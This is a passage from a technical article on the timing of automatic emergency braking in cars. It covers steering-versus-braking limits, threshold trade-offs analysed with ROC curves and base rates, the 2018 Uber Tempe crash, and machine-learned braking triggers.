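| 0 s | 20 m | infinite | 4.0 m/s² | 0.45 |
| 1.0 s | 17 m | 2.8 s | 6.3 m/s² | 0.70 |
| 1.5 s | 13 m | 1.5 s | 8.9 m/s² | 0.99 |

After 1.5 seconds the car behind has to brake as hard as it can, although the time to collision (TTC) is still 1.5 seconds. At this speed, the same TTC would leave time to spare if the obstacle were stationary. TTC indicates the danger late because it doesn't account for the front car's braking.

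But the result also depends on a guess about what the front car will do next. If its driver releases the brake after 1.5 seconds and carries on at the speed reached by then, the required deceleration is 3.1 m/s² rather than 8.9. Drivers often do this when slowing for a turn or junction. According to Pan and colleagues, Gelso and Sjöberg tried to suppress false alarms at junctions by using the road layout to predict how the vehicle ahead would slow.

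### The last moment to steer

A driver can swerve instead of braking. A car with constant sideways acceleration a moves y metres sideways in √(2y/a) seconds. At 6 m/s², moving 2 metres, enough to clear most of a car's width, takes 0.82 seconds.

Speed does not appear in that formula, but the time needed for braking grows in proportion to speed. With the values used here, braking and steering need the same time at 53 km/h. Above that speed, a driver can still avoid contact by swerving when it is too late to avoid it by braking.

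The crossover speed, above which a driver can wait longer to steer than to brake, depends on the assumptions. Ackermann and colleagues calculated 72 km/h for a full lane change of 3.6 metres at 7 m/s², with slightly stronger brakes. Adding the 0.1 seconds they allow elsewhere for the steering to take effect would raise it to 79 km/h. Esquer and colleagues simulated the swerve in more detail, with limits on how far and how fast a skilled driver can turn the wheel. For a stationary car straight ahead, they found a crossover of about 60 km/h, where steering needed 16.8 metres and braking 18.2. If the two cars overlapped by only half their width, the crossover was about 50 km/h.

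A slippery road lowers the crossover speed further. If the maximum braking deceleration falls from 9 to 5 m/s² and steering grip falls in proportion, braking takes 80 percent longer but swerving takes only 34 percent longer, because swerve time varies with the inverse square root of grip. The crossover speed drops from 53 to 39 km/h.

### Braking while the driver still has a way out

The table applies the dry-road values to a stationary obstacle and leaves out all delays. The last column gives the impact speed if AEB brakes only once the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle.

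| Speed | Last moment to brake (TTC) | Last moment to steer (TTC) | Impact speed if AEB waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.82 s | no contact |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.82 s | no contact |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.82 s | 47 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.82 s | 69 km/h |
| 145 km/h | 2.24 s | 0.82 s | 116 km/h |

In town, AEB can wait until the driver can no longer avoid the crash and still prevent it. On a fast road it has to brake earlier, and to avoid contact at 100 km/h it must start at least 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. Some of those drivers would have steered round the obstacle, so some activations will be unnecessary however good the sensors are.

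Ordinary overtaking seldom causes this conflict because the conflict depends on closing speed. A car doing 130 km/h that comes up behind a lorry doing 80 km/h closes at only 50 km/h, so braking can still prevent a collision after it is too late to steer around the lorry. The difficult cases are stationary or very slow vehicles on fast roads, such as the end of a queue, a car waiting to turn or a van parked partly in the lane. Some of these call for braking as early as possible, but in others the driver has already planned to go round. In its proposal to delay the US standard, NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

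One approach is to delay braking and accept some crashes at reduced speed. In *Model-Based Threat Assessment for Avoiding Arbitrary Vehicle Collisions*, Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg (2010) of Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology developed an algorithm that brakes only when it calculates that the driver can no longer avoid the collision by steering, braking or accelerating. On test-track and real traffic data, it timed braking in rear-end situations better than conventional algorithms did. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) describes a similar rule for cars that receive other vehicles' positions by radio. The system brakes only when braking can't be delayed any further and the driver can no longer evade the collision, and it does not brake while the driver is accelerating.

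Delaying braking is easier to justify if the system can check that the next lane will be free. Ackermann and colleagues designed a system that can steer as well as brake. At the last moment when braking could still avoid a collision, it predicts whether the next lane will be free at the last moment when steering could. In one simulation, the car was travelling at 100 km/h behind a car doing 25 km/h, with faster traffic approaching from behind in the next lane. When the system predicted a clear lane, it waited 1.2 seconds longer and swerved. When it predicted that a faster car would block the lane, it braked immediately. An AEB system that cannot steer could use the same check to decide when to brake, since braking early does not take away the driver's chance to steer if the next lane is already blocked.

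Another approach is to adjust braking to the driver's attention. In *A situation and threat assessment algorithm for a rear-end collision avoidance system*, Brännström, Sjöberg and Coelingh (2008) estimated distraction from steering movements and let the system brake earlier when the driver seemed distracted. They report that this did not significantly increase the risk of false interventions in 200 hours of real traffic. That is a short test for such a rare event, since a system that braked falsely once every thousand hours on average would have about an 80 percent chance of completing it with no false braking.

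Drivers rarely use all the available grip, so their comfort limits also help show when to brake. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) models how drivers brake and steer to work out whether they could still slow to the other vehicle's speed, or steer past it, with some distance to spare. For illustration, suppose a driver is comfortable braking at 3 m/s² and moving sideways at 2 m/s². At 80 km/h, the comfortable time to brake ends at a TTC of 3.7 seconds and the comfortable time to swerve 2 metres ends at 1.4 seconds. An attentive driver would therefore normally have acted before the last moment for full braking, at 1.23 seconds. With these values, AEB that brakes at the last moment interrupts comfortable swerves only above about 92 km/h. This threshold is higher than the physical limits suggest, but it is lower for drivers who like to pass close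 or whose cars are already partly clear of the obstacle.

### Braking in stages

Designers can also make early action less disruptive by responding in stages. A warning disrupts driving least, while gentle braking disrupts it a little more but gains distance if the threat is real. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) quotes a rule that brakes at 3 m/s² when the time to collision falls to 2.0 seconds, at 6 m/s² from 1.6 seconds and at 10 m/s² from 0.7 seconds.

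When a car approaches a stationary car at 80 km/h, the rule starts braking 44 metres away. The first stage lasts about half a second and slows the car by 6 km/h, whereas full braking would slow it by 19 km/h in that time. If the stationary car moves off during this stage, the driver has felt only a tug. If it doesn't, the second stage slows the approaching car to 40 km/h and the third stops it about 1.6 metres short of the other car.

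With the same thresholds, a car travelling at 100 km/h still hits the obstacle at 33 km/h. At 30 km/h, braking starts at a TTC of 2.0 seconds, when the driver still has more than a second and a half in which to stop. Fixed TTC thresholds suit only a narrow range of speeds, so another design in the same paper varies the thresholds with speed.

A car that brakes gently has to start early, when the situation might still resolve itself. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) therefore limits the first stage of braking, for example to times to collision below 2 seconds. With partial braking of 4 m/s², the first stage can then prevent a crash by itself only up to 58 km/h. Above that speed, it only reduces the car's speed before full braking starts. The limit hardly affects full braking, which at 9 m/s² needs more than 2 seconds only above 130 km/h.

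### Pedestrians who may stop

A moving car cannot change its path much in half a second, but a person on foot can stop within a step. So a system that brakes only once the pedestrian can no longer avoid the collision will brake just before impact.

Esquer and colleagues assumed that a walking person needs about 1 metre to stop, and let their simulated system intervene only when the pedestrian was within 1 metre of the car's path. How much time that leaves depends on which part of the car would hit the person. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h takes 1.7 seconds to get from that point to a spot three quarters of the way across the front of the car, and AEB could avoid the collision even when the car was travelling at 100 km/h. A pedestrian who would be hit by the near corner reaches it in about 0.85 seconds, so AEB could avoid the collision at 40 km/h but not at 50. The limit was also 40 km/h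 for an adult running at 8 km/h towards the middle of the car.

Widening the zone by half a metre would let the system brake 0.36 seconds earlier for a walking pedestrian, which would raise the speed from which it can avoid a collision by about 26 km/h. The car would then also brake for everyone who walks up and stops between 1 and 1.5 metres from its path, which on a narrow street could include anybody waiting at the kerb.

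*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* describes a 2019 study in which Haus, Sherony and Gabler applied hypothetical AEB systems to data on real US pedestrian crashes. Faster systems and those that triggered at higher TTCs avoided a larger share of crashes, whether they braked late and hard or early and gently. Crash data include only pedestrians who did not stop, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the earlier triggers would have braked for pedestrians who did.

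Designers can combine early gentle braking with a stricter condition for full braking. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) compares several algorithms for cyclists and pedestrians, all of which brake at 4 m/s² when the time to collision (TTC) is between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds. One then brakes fully, at 9 m/s², based on TTC alone. Another also requires that neither the car nor the cyclist can still evade, and a third requires this only of the car. The third can start full braking earlier than the second because it assumes the cyclist has not noticed the car.

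### A braking rule in 400,000 simulated encounters

Pan and colleagues tested a rule based on time to brake and the brake threat number. Their system is a backup for automated vehicles, so it has no driver to wait for, but the timing problem is the same. It has its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and can brake if the main driving software misses a hazard.

The system checks only for objects in the corridor that the car's body will sweep along its planned path. On bends, the shape of the checked area affects when the system reacts. In simulations with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path, a system using a simpler parallelogram-shaped area detected the obstacle in every run, but the car still hit it in 36.1 percent of them because, on tight bends, the obstacle was already too close when it entered the area. With the corridor that follows the car's body, there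 were no collisions.

For a reliably tracked object, the rule triggers braking if, in three successive scans, the time to brake has almost run out or the brake threat number has reached 1. A score that combines the two measures can trigger braking slightly earlier. When an object has just appeared and its speed is still unknown, the rule can trigger braking based on position alone.

Pan and colleagues ran 200,000 trials with a braking vehicle ahead, at speeds of 3 to 30 km/h and with realistic brake delays. Of the 140,292 collisions that prompt braking could have avoided, the rule missed 75. All 75 were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which neither measure reached its threshold before contact. At 3 km/h a car needs only 5 centimetres to stop, less than the 8 centimetres it travels between two scans, so the measures have little time to reach their thresholds. These collisions would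 scrape bumpers rather than cause injuries.

The trials provide almost no evidence about unnecessary braking. Only 18 of the 200,000 were harmless, because the vehicle ahead always braked and the car behind held its speed. The rule braked in 4 of those 18, which is consistent with a true rate of unnecessary braking anywhere from about 6 to 48 percent. The 99.99 percent precision that Pan and colleagues report mainly reflects how few harmless trials there were. The speeds also stayed in the range where AEB can wait until the driver could no longer swerve, so the trials did not test the conflict on fast roads.

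The second set of 200,000 trials, in which a pedestrian-sized target crossed the corridor from the side, is more informative. The rule braked in 799 of the 71,497 harmless trials (1.1 percent) and in 26,276 of the 34,663 avoidable collisions (76 percent). The 76 percent counts brake commands, not crashes prevented. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before impact. The brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, so a command that late could stop the car only from about 8 km/h or less, though slowing down might give the pedestrian time to get clear.

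The rule brakes only after several urgent scans in a row, but a pedestrian is narrow and soon leaves the corridor, which explains most of the difference from the first set. Pan and colleagues chose that requirement to keep unnecessary emergency stops rare, and they rely on the main driving software to handle any pedestrian who is visible for longer.

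## The trade-off between false activations and missed hazards

The rule that Pan and colleagues tested waits for several urgent scans before braking, which keeps unnecessary stops rare but causes it to miss about a quarter of avoidable crossing collisions. Every AEB system makes a similar trade-off. Signal detection theory, which grew largely out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s, describes this trade-off mathematically.

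### One score, one threshold, two error rates

Braking software computes a score from its measurements, such as the brake threat number or a learned risk score, and brakes when the score passes the trigger threshold. Real threats tend to score higher than harmless situations, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold will miss some threats, trigger braking in some harmless situations, or both.

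Two rates describe the result. Recall is also called the true positive rate, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains that the threshold rejects everything at one end of the curve and accepts everything at the other.

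*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a golf cart fitted with a car radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal. The software measures the share of pixels that lie on edges in the patch of the image where the radar points, because people and vehicles have more edges than empty road. This check is a hand-written formula and uses no machine learning. One researcher labelled 317 patches, of which 159 contained an obstacle. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

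| Threshold (share of edge pixels) | Obstacles confirmed | Other patches wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.025 | 99.4% | 51% |
| 0.050 | 82% | 17% |
| 0.080 | 82% | 15% |
| 0.100 | 79% | 15% |
| 0.150 | 47% | 3% |

The researchers chose 0.025. Compared with 0.080, this setting confirmed 28 more obstacles and wrongly confirmed 56 more patches.

People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which here is 0.898, so a randomly chosen obstacle patch scores higher than a randomly chosen patch without an obstacle about 90 percent of the time. An engineer can't choose a threshold from the area alone, and two systems with the same area can differ in the part of the curve that matters for braking.

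### What moves the curve

Changing the threshold reduces either false activations or missed hazards but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to improve the score that the system compares with the threshold, by using a better sensor, using a better model or observing the object for longer.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* tests several versions of its braking rule by replaying 41 simulated runs that ended in a front collision and 62 harmless runs. One comparison changed only the required deceleration at which the rule triggers. At 2 m/s², the rule braked at least a second before impact in 31 of the 41 collisions and braked without cause in 23 of the 62 harmless runs. At 4 m/s², the figures were 29 and 17. The higher threshold therefore led to six fewer false activations, but the rule braked at least a second before impact in two fewer collisions.

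Other changes affected what the rule measured. Two versions each braked without cause in 24 harmless runs, but one caught 34 collisions and the other 28, so they lie on different trade-off curves. The better version ignored the outer parts of each detected box, which had caused the false braking for parked cars. It also used a slightly wider corridor and triggered earlier.

The final version narrowed the corridor to 1.3 metres on each side of the planned path to suppress false braking. In the first set of full simulations with this version, the car was still at fault in 12 collisions. In six of them, the obstacle was about 2 metres to the side and entered the corridor too late or never.

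### Rare threats and the base rate

Precision depends on how common real threats are as well as on the curve. In the golf-cart data, the camera check's precision was 0.77 to 0.78 in daytime and 0.27 in the evening. The researchers blamed street lights and reflections, but judging by counts worked out from their percentages, precision probably fell because obstacles were rarer in the evening. An obstacle was present in 14 of 92 evening patches, compared with 145 of 225 in daytime. The check wrongly confirmed a similar share of the patches without an obstacle at both times, 38 of 78 (49 percent) in the evening and 42 of 80 (53 percent) in daytime.

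Threats that require automatic braking are rare on real roads. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs automatic braking once in 500,000 km, averages 50 km/h and has software that decides 20 times a second whether to brake. The car takes 10,000 hours, or 36 million seconds, to drive that distance, and the software makes 720 million decisions. If engineers accept one false activation for each justified one, the software can brake wrongly in only one of those decisions, an error rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, and half of all activations would still be false. Li Auto reports more than 100 justified activations for each false one. With the same inputs, reaching that ratio would require an error rate below 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

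A classifier that is right in 99.99 percent of harmless cases would make about seven false decisions an hour here, or 72,000 for each activation the car needed, even though that accuracy is excellent by ordinary standards.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that a ROC curve can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. Nearly all of the area under the curve comes from thresholds with false positive rates too high for any carmaker to use. If the horizontal axis were one kilometre long, the region with a false positive rate below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ would be 1.4 micrometres wide.

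### Counting episodes instead of frames

The per-decision error rate shows the scale of the problem, but it is a poor way to compare systems. If software that makes 20 decisions a second wrongly calls for braking for half a second, it makes ten false decisions, but the driver feels one false activation. Software that made 40 decisions a second and caused the same number of false activations would have half as many per decision. Time spent waiting at red lights also lowers the rate.

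Counting false activations by frame or by run can give quite different impressions of the same change. In the simulated runs, an early version of the GatedVLA braking rule braked without cause in 769 frames and the final version in 164, a fall of 79 percent. The number of runs with such braking fell by half, from 38 to 19.

Frame counts also hide dangerous misses. A tracker that loses the car ahead for 0.4 seconds in a minute of driving misses 8 of 1,200 frames, so its recall is still 99.3 percent. Gaps longer than 0.4 seconds led to crashes in the motorway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues.

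A fairer method groups consecutive frames into one episode, then reports false activations per kilometre or hour of driving and missed activations as a share of real threats. Wang and colleagues counted this way for the first 10 million km, during which Li Auto's software recorded when it would have braked but did not brake. Reviewers judged each recorded trigger as one event, and a second check followed. This method still requires a definition of an episode, such as whether braking twice for the same bridge counts as one error or two.

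The golf cart's camera check had a recall of 0.994 per frame. Counted by episode, the cart braked in all 33 staged threats, which took place at 20 to 30 km/h and included stationary obstacles, bicycles and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles. It also braked in all three sessions where objects were near the cart but outside its path. With samples this small, the true miss rate could be as high as 9 percent, and the true rate of braking for objects beside the path could be anywhere from 37 to 100 percent.

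The researchers expect that raising the edge threshold to 0.080 would greatly reduce the false braking. That is doubtful for these three sessions, because the objects were real and the camera correctly confirmed them. The published braking rule checks the edge score, the distance (3 to 25 metres) and whether the TTC is below 3.5 seconds, but not how far to the side the object is. At 30 km/h, a TTC of 3.5 seconds is also about three seconds before the last moment to brake. The cart had a perfect record in the staged threats largely because of this early trigger. It also braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving. A review found a real obstacle in the cart's path each time, but the cart often braked before a driver would have.

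### Setting the threshold from the costs

If engineers can put a cost on each error, they can calculate the best threshold. Let p be the probability that braking is necessary, given everything the software has measured. Let M be the cost of failing to brake when it is necessary and F the cost of braking when it is not. Not braking costs p × M on average, and braking costs (1 − p) × F. Braking is the cheaper choice when

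p > F / (F + M).

If a missed activation is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, the system should brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds about 0.1 percent. If it is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 2 percent.

Because real threats are rare, even a threshold of 0.1 percent is hard to reach. With the illustrative figures above, the probability of a threat before any measurements are considered is one in 720 million. Raising it to 0.1 percent takes a pattern of measurements about 720,000 times as common in real threats as in harmless driving. That ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. Lowering the threshold prevents enough extra misses to outweigh the extra false activations only to the left of that point.

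The calculation also depends on the score being a true probability. If the software gives a score of 2 percent when the true probability is 0.2 percent, a carmaker that relies on the score will accept about ten times as many false activations per justified one as it intended.

For warnings, the calculation must also include the driver's reaction. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, combined models of the sensors, the vehicle and the driver to produce a "system operating characteristic" curve, which plots the probability that an alert prevents a collision against the probability that the alert was unnecessary. Kuchar used these curves to set thresholds and compare sensors.

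In an MIT master's thesis, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones (2007) applied the method to FCW. For a car approaching a stationary object at 60 mph (97 km/h), Jones calculated that a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must hear the warning at a TTC of 3.2 seconds, and one who needs 3 seconds must hear it at 4.8. The earlier warning will more often come in situations that would have resolved themselves. Jones also points out that changing the threshold can move the curve itself. If only missed hazards matter, the formula favours warning as early as possible, but drivers who hear too many unnecessary warnings start to ignore them, and then even justified warnings prevent fewer crashes.

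### What each error costs

A missed activation does no harm if the driver brakes in time. Otherwise, the harm depends on the speed and on who is hit. A rear-end collision at a closing speed of 20 km/h usually damages bumpers, but a pedestrian hit at the same speed has no bodywork for protection. This is a reason to set a lower activation threshold for people than for cars, although pedestrians also turn out to be harmless far more often than stationary cars do, because they stop at the kerb.

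The main physical danger of false braking is a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² for one second and then stops braking, the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at 4.5 m/s². If the front car keeps braking, the car behind hits it at a closing speed of about 28 km/h, even if its driver brakes fully after reacting. A false activation is therefore much less dangerous if the software cancels it quickly.

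In GatedVLA's first set of 150 simulated scenes, adding emergency braking cut the number in which the car caused a collision from 35 to 12. The number in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 25. The competition's scoring did not treat being hit from behind as the car's fault, so it favoured early braking. GatedVLA warns that this would be a severe hazard on real roads.

The third harm of a false activation is that the driver may switch the system off. Suppose, again for illustration, that a car has 200,000 km left to drive and needs automatic braking once every 500,000 km on average, or 0.4 times over the rest of its life. If one false activation in 20 makes the driver switch the system off for good, each false activation adds 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent, of the harm of a missed one. If a false activation would otherwise do a thousandth as much harm as a missed one, this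 raises the braking threshold from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. The added harm is smaller if the system comes back on whenever the car starts.

Drivers can also stop responding to warnings without switching them off. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), a study of cockpit alerts, cites earlier work which found that a person with an alarm does better than a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

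### How much false braking to accept

Carmakers and safety groups disagree about how to balance false activations against missed hazards. The argument in the United States centres on NHTSA's 2024 standard, which requires cars to avoid contact at higher speeds than earlier tests did. *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (Automotive News, 2024) reports that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (a carmakers' association), Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the parts maker Bosch called the rule too strict, saying that its test speeds and conditions might not be feasible and would lead to more false activations. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions against the rule and clarified some of its requirements.

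When the agency proposed a two-year delay in November 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that the extra time would make the systems reliable and trusted. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it would further endanger road users. The group found the delay especially puzzling because the same government department is speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

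Carmakers are right that, with the same sensors and software, a rule demanding fewer misses will push the threshold down and cause more false braking. Supporters of the rule can reply that better technology can reduce misses without adding false braking, and that a deadline gives companies a reason to develop it. AAA's tests in the dark partly support them, since the same four models improved greatly between 2019 and 2025. But every run had a dummy in front of the car, so the tests cannot show whether false braking also rose. To settle the question, carmakers would have to publish how often the same car brakes falsely at its present settings and at settings that would meet the rule.

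The buyer of the car experiences every false activation, as do the drivers behind, but the victim of a missed hazard may be a pedestrian who had no part in choosing the car. A company that sets the activation threshold by customer complaints will therefore tend to set it higher than a regulator who counts every injury equally would.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, had a human operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how a measure against false alarms contributed to the outcome.

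Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency it delayed braking for one second, a step Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software did not alert them when it began. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the vehicle perform extreme manoeuvres. If the collision was still avoidable after the second, the vehicle braked as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

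The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two and, 2.6 seconds before the impact, classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or moving along the next lane. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

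The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before the impact. At 1.2 seconds it detected that she was in the car's path, and the one-second delay began. The alert sounded at 0.2 seconds. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The delay was only part of the failure, because most of the lost time came earlier, while the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her. If the car had braked immediately, within its own limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at roughly 35 km/h.

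Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own AEB whenever the car drove itself. The companies' reasons were that the two sets of radars used the same frequency and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its AEB would have braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h.

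The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision. It accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre can be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms, but objected that Uber had also removed other protections. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, but Uber had withdrawn the second operator about five months before the crash and relied on one person to stay attentive.

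Uber's worry about sudden braking was understandable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it, let the vehicle brake hard even when it could only reduce the impact, and kept Volvo's AEB switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, where sudden braking is less dangerous and the software has more time to decide. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before,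 early enough to avoid hitting her.

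## Machine-learned decisions to brake

A better score can reduce both false activations and misses, whereas changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other. In most cars, engineers write the formula for the score by hand. Some researchers and carmakers now train a neural network on recorded driving to compute it.

### What hand-written rules leave out

A rule based on time to collision (TTC) uses the distance and closing speed at one moment, so it ignores, for example, that the car ahead has spent the last three seconds slowing and drifting towards a turning lane. Engineers can add a condition for that case, but every condition needs its own thresholds, and the next junction may need different ones. Wang and colleagues, who built Li Auto's learned trigger, also blame sensor noise and tracking errors for the failures of fixed thresholds. If a track jumps sideways by half a metre,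 a formula may predict a collision, whereas a network trained on the same tracker's output has had many such jumps in its training data that no collision followed.

Most rules also assume that the driver's own car will keep its present speed and rate of turn. When the driver is about to steer into a bend, the path predicted this way may run into cars parked on the outside of the bend. *BLInD* (Pegado, Hire and colleagues, 2026) replaces only this assumption. Its network, developed at the British driving-software company Wayve, takes the vehicle type and about a second of the car's speed, steering curvature and indicator signals. It outputs up to ten paths the driver might plausibly follow over the next 2 seconds, and the rule brakes only if every path ends in a collision.

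On about 98,000 harmless samples chosen to provoke false triggers, the single assumed path caused false triggers in 1.51 percent, or about 1,480 samples. Ten learned paths caused false triggers in 0.06 percent, or about 60 samples, and lowered the score on 228 staged collision scenarios only from 100 to 98.7 percent. Adding paths by formula did not work. With a fan of five evenly spread curves, the score on the staged collisions fell to 34.7 percent because one of the curves nearly always missed the obstacle.

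These rates do not apply to real driving, because Pegado and colleagues gave every method the true future positions of all other road users, which no real car has, and they describe the harmless set as a stress test. One advantage of the design, which the paper does not discuss, is that the network receives no information about obstacles. If it did, it could learn from ordinary driving that people brake for stopped cars, predict that this driver will too, and so prevent the rule from braking when the driver is looking at a phone.

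### Trial and error in a simulator

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let software learn the whole braking decision by trial and error. In their simulator, a car approached a pedestrian at 10 to 60 km/h. Every 0.1 seconds, the software used the car's speed and the pedestrian's recent positions to choose between no braking and deceleration of 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². After each attempt it received a numerical reward, and a neural network learned to estimate which choice would bring the most reward in the long run.

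The reward therefore sets the trade-off between unnecessary braking and collisions, which a threshold sets in other systems. The system lost points for braking, and lost more when the pedestrian was far away. The penalty for a collision was 100 points plus a small amount that grew with the square of the speed. With the published weights, a full stop from 60 km/h that begins 20 metres from the pedestrian loses about 4 points, so braking has the higher expected reward once the chance of a collision exceeds roughly 4 percent. Reducing the impact speed from 60 to 30 km/h lowers the penalty by only about 2 points, although Chae and colleagues added the speed term so that the car would slow down before a collision it could not avoid.

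Training became unstable as the software improved, because collisions became rare and the network had few new ones to learn from. Chae and colleagues kept past collisions in a separate "trauma memory" and added 10 of them to every batch of 32 ordinary examples. The results settled after about 2,000 attempts with this memory but kept fluctuating without it.

The trained system avoided every collision when the pedestrian stepped out at a TTC of 1.5 seconds or more, in 10,000 trials at each value tested. It also never stopped for pedestrians who didn't cross, but they all stood still throughout. No pedestrian in the trials walked up to the kerb and then stopped, which is the hard case for pedestrian braking. Half of the simulated pedestrians crossed in front of the car, so a 4 percent threshold suited the simulator far better than it would suit a shopping street.

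### A fast rule and a slow model

*Dual-AEB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule and adds a language model that also processes images. The rule projects the car and its surroundings 3 seconds ahead and makes a first decision. Software passes this decision to the model as text, for instance that a collision with a black vehicle is 1.2 seconds away, along with recent camera images. The model describes the scene, then the important objects, and finally outputs a braking signal between 0 and 1, which can overrule the rule. To stop the model from copying the rule, Zhang and colleagues made the first decision wrong in half of the training examples.

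The design targets perception errors that no formula can catch afterwards, such as the detector reporting a face in a bus advertisement as a pedestrian. On dashcam recordings of accidents, it had a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 74 percent, much better than the 27 and 39 percent of a simple image detector. But a third of the test samples required emergency braking. These figures imply that the model also called for emergency braking in about 14 percent of the samples that didn't require it, which would make it unusable on the road, where emergencies are rare.

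Zhang and colleagues also tested the system in a simulator by adding it to software that drove the car. One driving program had 70 collisions per 100 scenarios on its own. The rule alone reduced this to 56, the language model alone to 53, and both together to 51, so the rule alone achieved most of the combined reduction.

The model's computing time is the larger obstacle. On a computer of the kind fitted in cars, the full version took 11.4 seconds per decision, or 4.9 after optimisation. A version that skipped the descriptions took 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 27 metres, its braking distance on a dry road. A model this slow can warn the driver early or prepare the system for a risky scene, but the rule must be able to brake without waiting for it.

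### Examples of when to brake

Other researchers train a network on labelled examples and must decide which moments to label "brake". Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, a paper from the dashcam company Nexar, checked three public collections of accident videos and found that the car carrying the camera was not involved in 40 to 92 percent of the accidents. A network trained on such videos learns to raise the alarm for crashes that do not involve its own car, such as one two lanes away.

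Two collision-prediction models were trained on collisions and near misses involving the car carrying the camera. They work directly from video, without first producing a list of objects. On 1,344 clips, half of them harmless, the larger model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for a forward collision warning (FCW) program that used distance thresholds and gave many false warnings in dense traffic. The FCW program was open-source and used only a camera, so the gap may be smaller for a carmaker's own system.

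Ten people with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would have started to act, and across 726 collisions the median was 1.7 seconds before impact. The larger model's alarm came 3.9 seconds before impact on average. That timing could suit a warning, but a car that braked hard so early would often do so before an attentive driver had any reason to.

Drivers' own braking is another source of labels, but traffic recordings rarely show whether someone braked out of fear or for a red light. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) therefore uses a moving driving simulator, in which participants followed a vehicle that braked and, in some trials, had to intervene to avoid a crash. The network learned to predict when people brake from the headway, the time to collision and the required deceleration. Hand-written rules use the same quantities, so the network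 changes how the software combines them but adds no information about the scene.

### How Li Auto trained its trigger

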